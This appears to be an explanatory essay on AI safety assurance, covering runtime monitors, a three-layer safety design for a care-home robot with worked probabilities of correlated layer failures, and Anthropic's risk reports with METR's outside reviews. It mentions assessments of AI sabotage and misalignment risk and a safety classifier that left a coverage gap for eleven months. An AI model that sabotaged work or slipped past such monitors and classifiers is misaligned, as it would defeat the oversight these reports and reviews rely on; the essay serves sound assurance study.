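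Ammann acknowledges that as AI produces more proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore also funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and monitors that check whether new observations fit the environment model. Such a monitor could detect that a warehouse worker is running, which the original proof could not, but it might do so only when the worker is already in front of the vehicle.

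Starting with cybersecurity avoids the hardest modelling problems, so success there would be only weak evidence that the approach works for power grids or hospitals.

### Three layers that depend on one another

Bensalem and colleagues discuss dependence in more detail. They propose three safety layers around an AI agent, in which the guarantee of one layer supplies the assumption of the next. In their example, a carer sends a robot to check on residents in three rooms of a care home:

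- The user layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's rules. It would reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
- The operational layer checks that current conditions are within the operating domain. It blocks a visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer controls movement and stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

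The claim is that all three layers work correctly. As an illustration, Bensalem and colleagues suppose that the layers do so with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92%. Writing these as p_U, p_O and p_F, they compare several ways to calculate the probability that the whole system is safe:

| What the assessor knows | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the three probabilities | p_U + p_O + p_F − 2 | 77.0% |
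| Also that each pair of layers fails together 2% of the time | Previous result + 3 × 2% | 83.0% |
| Also that all three fail together 0.4% of the time | Previous result − 0.4% | 82.6% |
| How well each layer works when the earlier ones have worked (94% and 96%) | 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 | 85.7% |
| That the layers are independent | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 | 78.7% |

They present the formula in the second row as a lower bound, but its result is higher than the exact figure in the third row. Adding the pairs overcounts the cases in which all three layers fail, so the formula gives an upper bound. The same information also gives a valid lower bound, because all three layers cannot fail together more often than any two of them do. That bound is 83% minus 2%, or 81%.

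Both 82.6% and 85.7% come from exact formulas, so they cannot describe the same robot. If the operational layer works 90% of the time overall but 94% of the time when the user layer has worked, the two layers must fail together 4.3% of the time, not 2%. Bensalem and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the benefit of the user layer filtering out bad plans. With the individual probabilities fixed, this benefit is the same as a positive correlation between the layers' failures.

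They warn that if one language model underlies several layers, a single weakness could make them all fail at once, and that the system's true risk rises as joint failures become more common. But when a claim needs every layer to work, as with the warehouse vehicle's detection and braking, more joint failures lower the risk if each layer's own probability of failure stays the same. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, all three layers would work 90% of the time, compared with 78.7% if the failures were independent.

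The warning is still justified in two situations. First, a shared language model may lower each layer's probability of working. Second, one working layer is enough to prevent some hazards. For instance, the user layer and the operational layer can both take the time of day into account, so either might stop the robot from entering a room during rest hours. If their failures are independent, both miss this hazard 0.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.10). If the user layer fails only when the operational layer also fails, both miss it 5% of the time.

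An assessor should therefore ask, for each hazard, whether every layer has to work or one is enough. A single figure for the whole robot can go up while protection against a particular hazard gets worse.

Bensalem and colleagues suggest reducing the dependence by using a model of the robot's movement that has nothing in common with the language model in the functional layer, and by using different language models in the other layers. They acknowledge that using different language models only partly reduces the dependence, because leading models have learned from much of the same text and every layer still examines the same plan.

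### A company risk report and its outside review

Some AI companies now publish risk reports about models already in use. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued, among other things, that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and concluded that the report does not adequately support it. The risk could still be very low, but readers should be less confident of this than the report suggests.

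A review of this kind adds evidence, but that evidence has its own dependencies. METR's reviewers judged the reasoning separately, which can expose a bad inference, but they relied on non-public material from Anthropic. If one of the company's internal measurements was wrong, both Anthropic's report and the review could repeat the error. The same applies to METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, since the company gave METR an unredacted copy and other material (METR, 2026). A reviewer needs raw data or its own tests to check the facts as well as the reasoning.

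Revising a report in response to a review also makes the two less independent. Such corrections are sensible, but any later agreement between company and reviewer is weaker evidence, as is agreement between a proof and tests that a team has reconciled. METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review because it expected Anthropic to change the public report. Publishing both versions lets readers see where the company and reviewer originally differed.

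Anthropic's next report came out in August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept the rating for automated research at "low" but was less sure of it, because its best tests of the relevant tasks had become saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. Any other argument that relied on those tests to show that models lack an ability would have lost its support at the same time.

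Anthropic also disclosed that a classifier, a program that detects dangerous requests, had a gap in its coverage for eleven months before the company noticed. Anthropic revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks because of the gap. A safety case that assumed complete coverage during those months would have been wrong about that safeguard, even if many other documents repeated the assumption.

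Ratings such as "low" don't show how much of the doubt comes from one source, but numbers might not solve this. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of quantified confidence and one had a positive view. A company could keep its verbal ratings and publish an assumption register that lists which ratings depend on each test, classifier and internal measurement. A reviewer could then suppose that one of these had failed, as the classifier did, and check which ratings would have to change.
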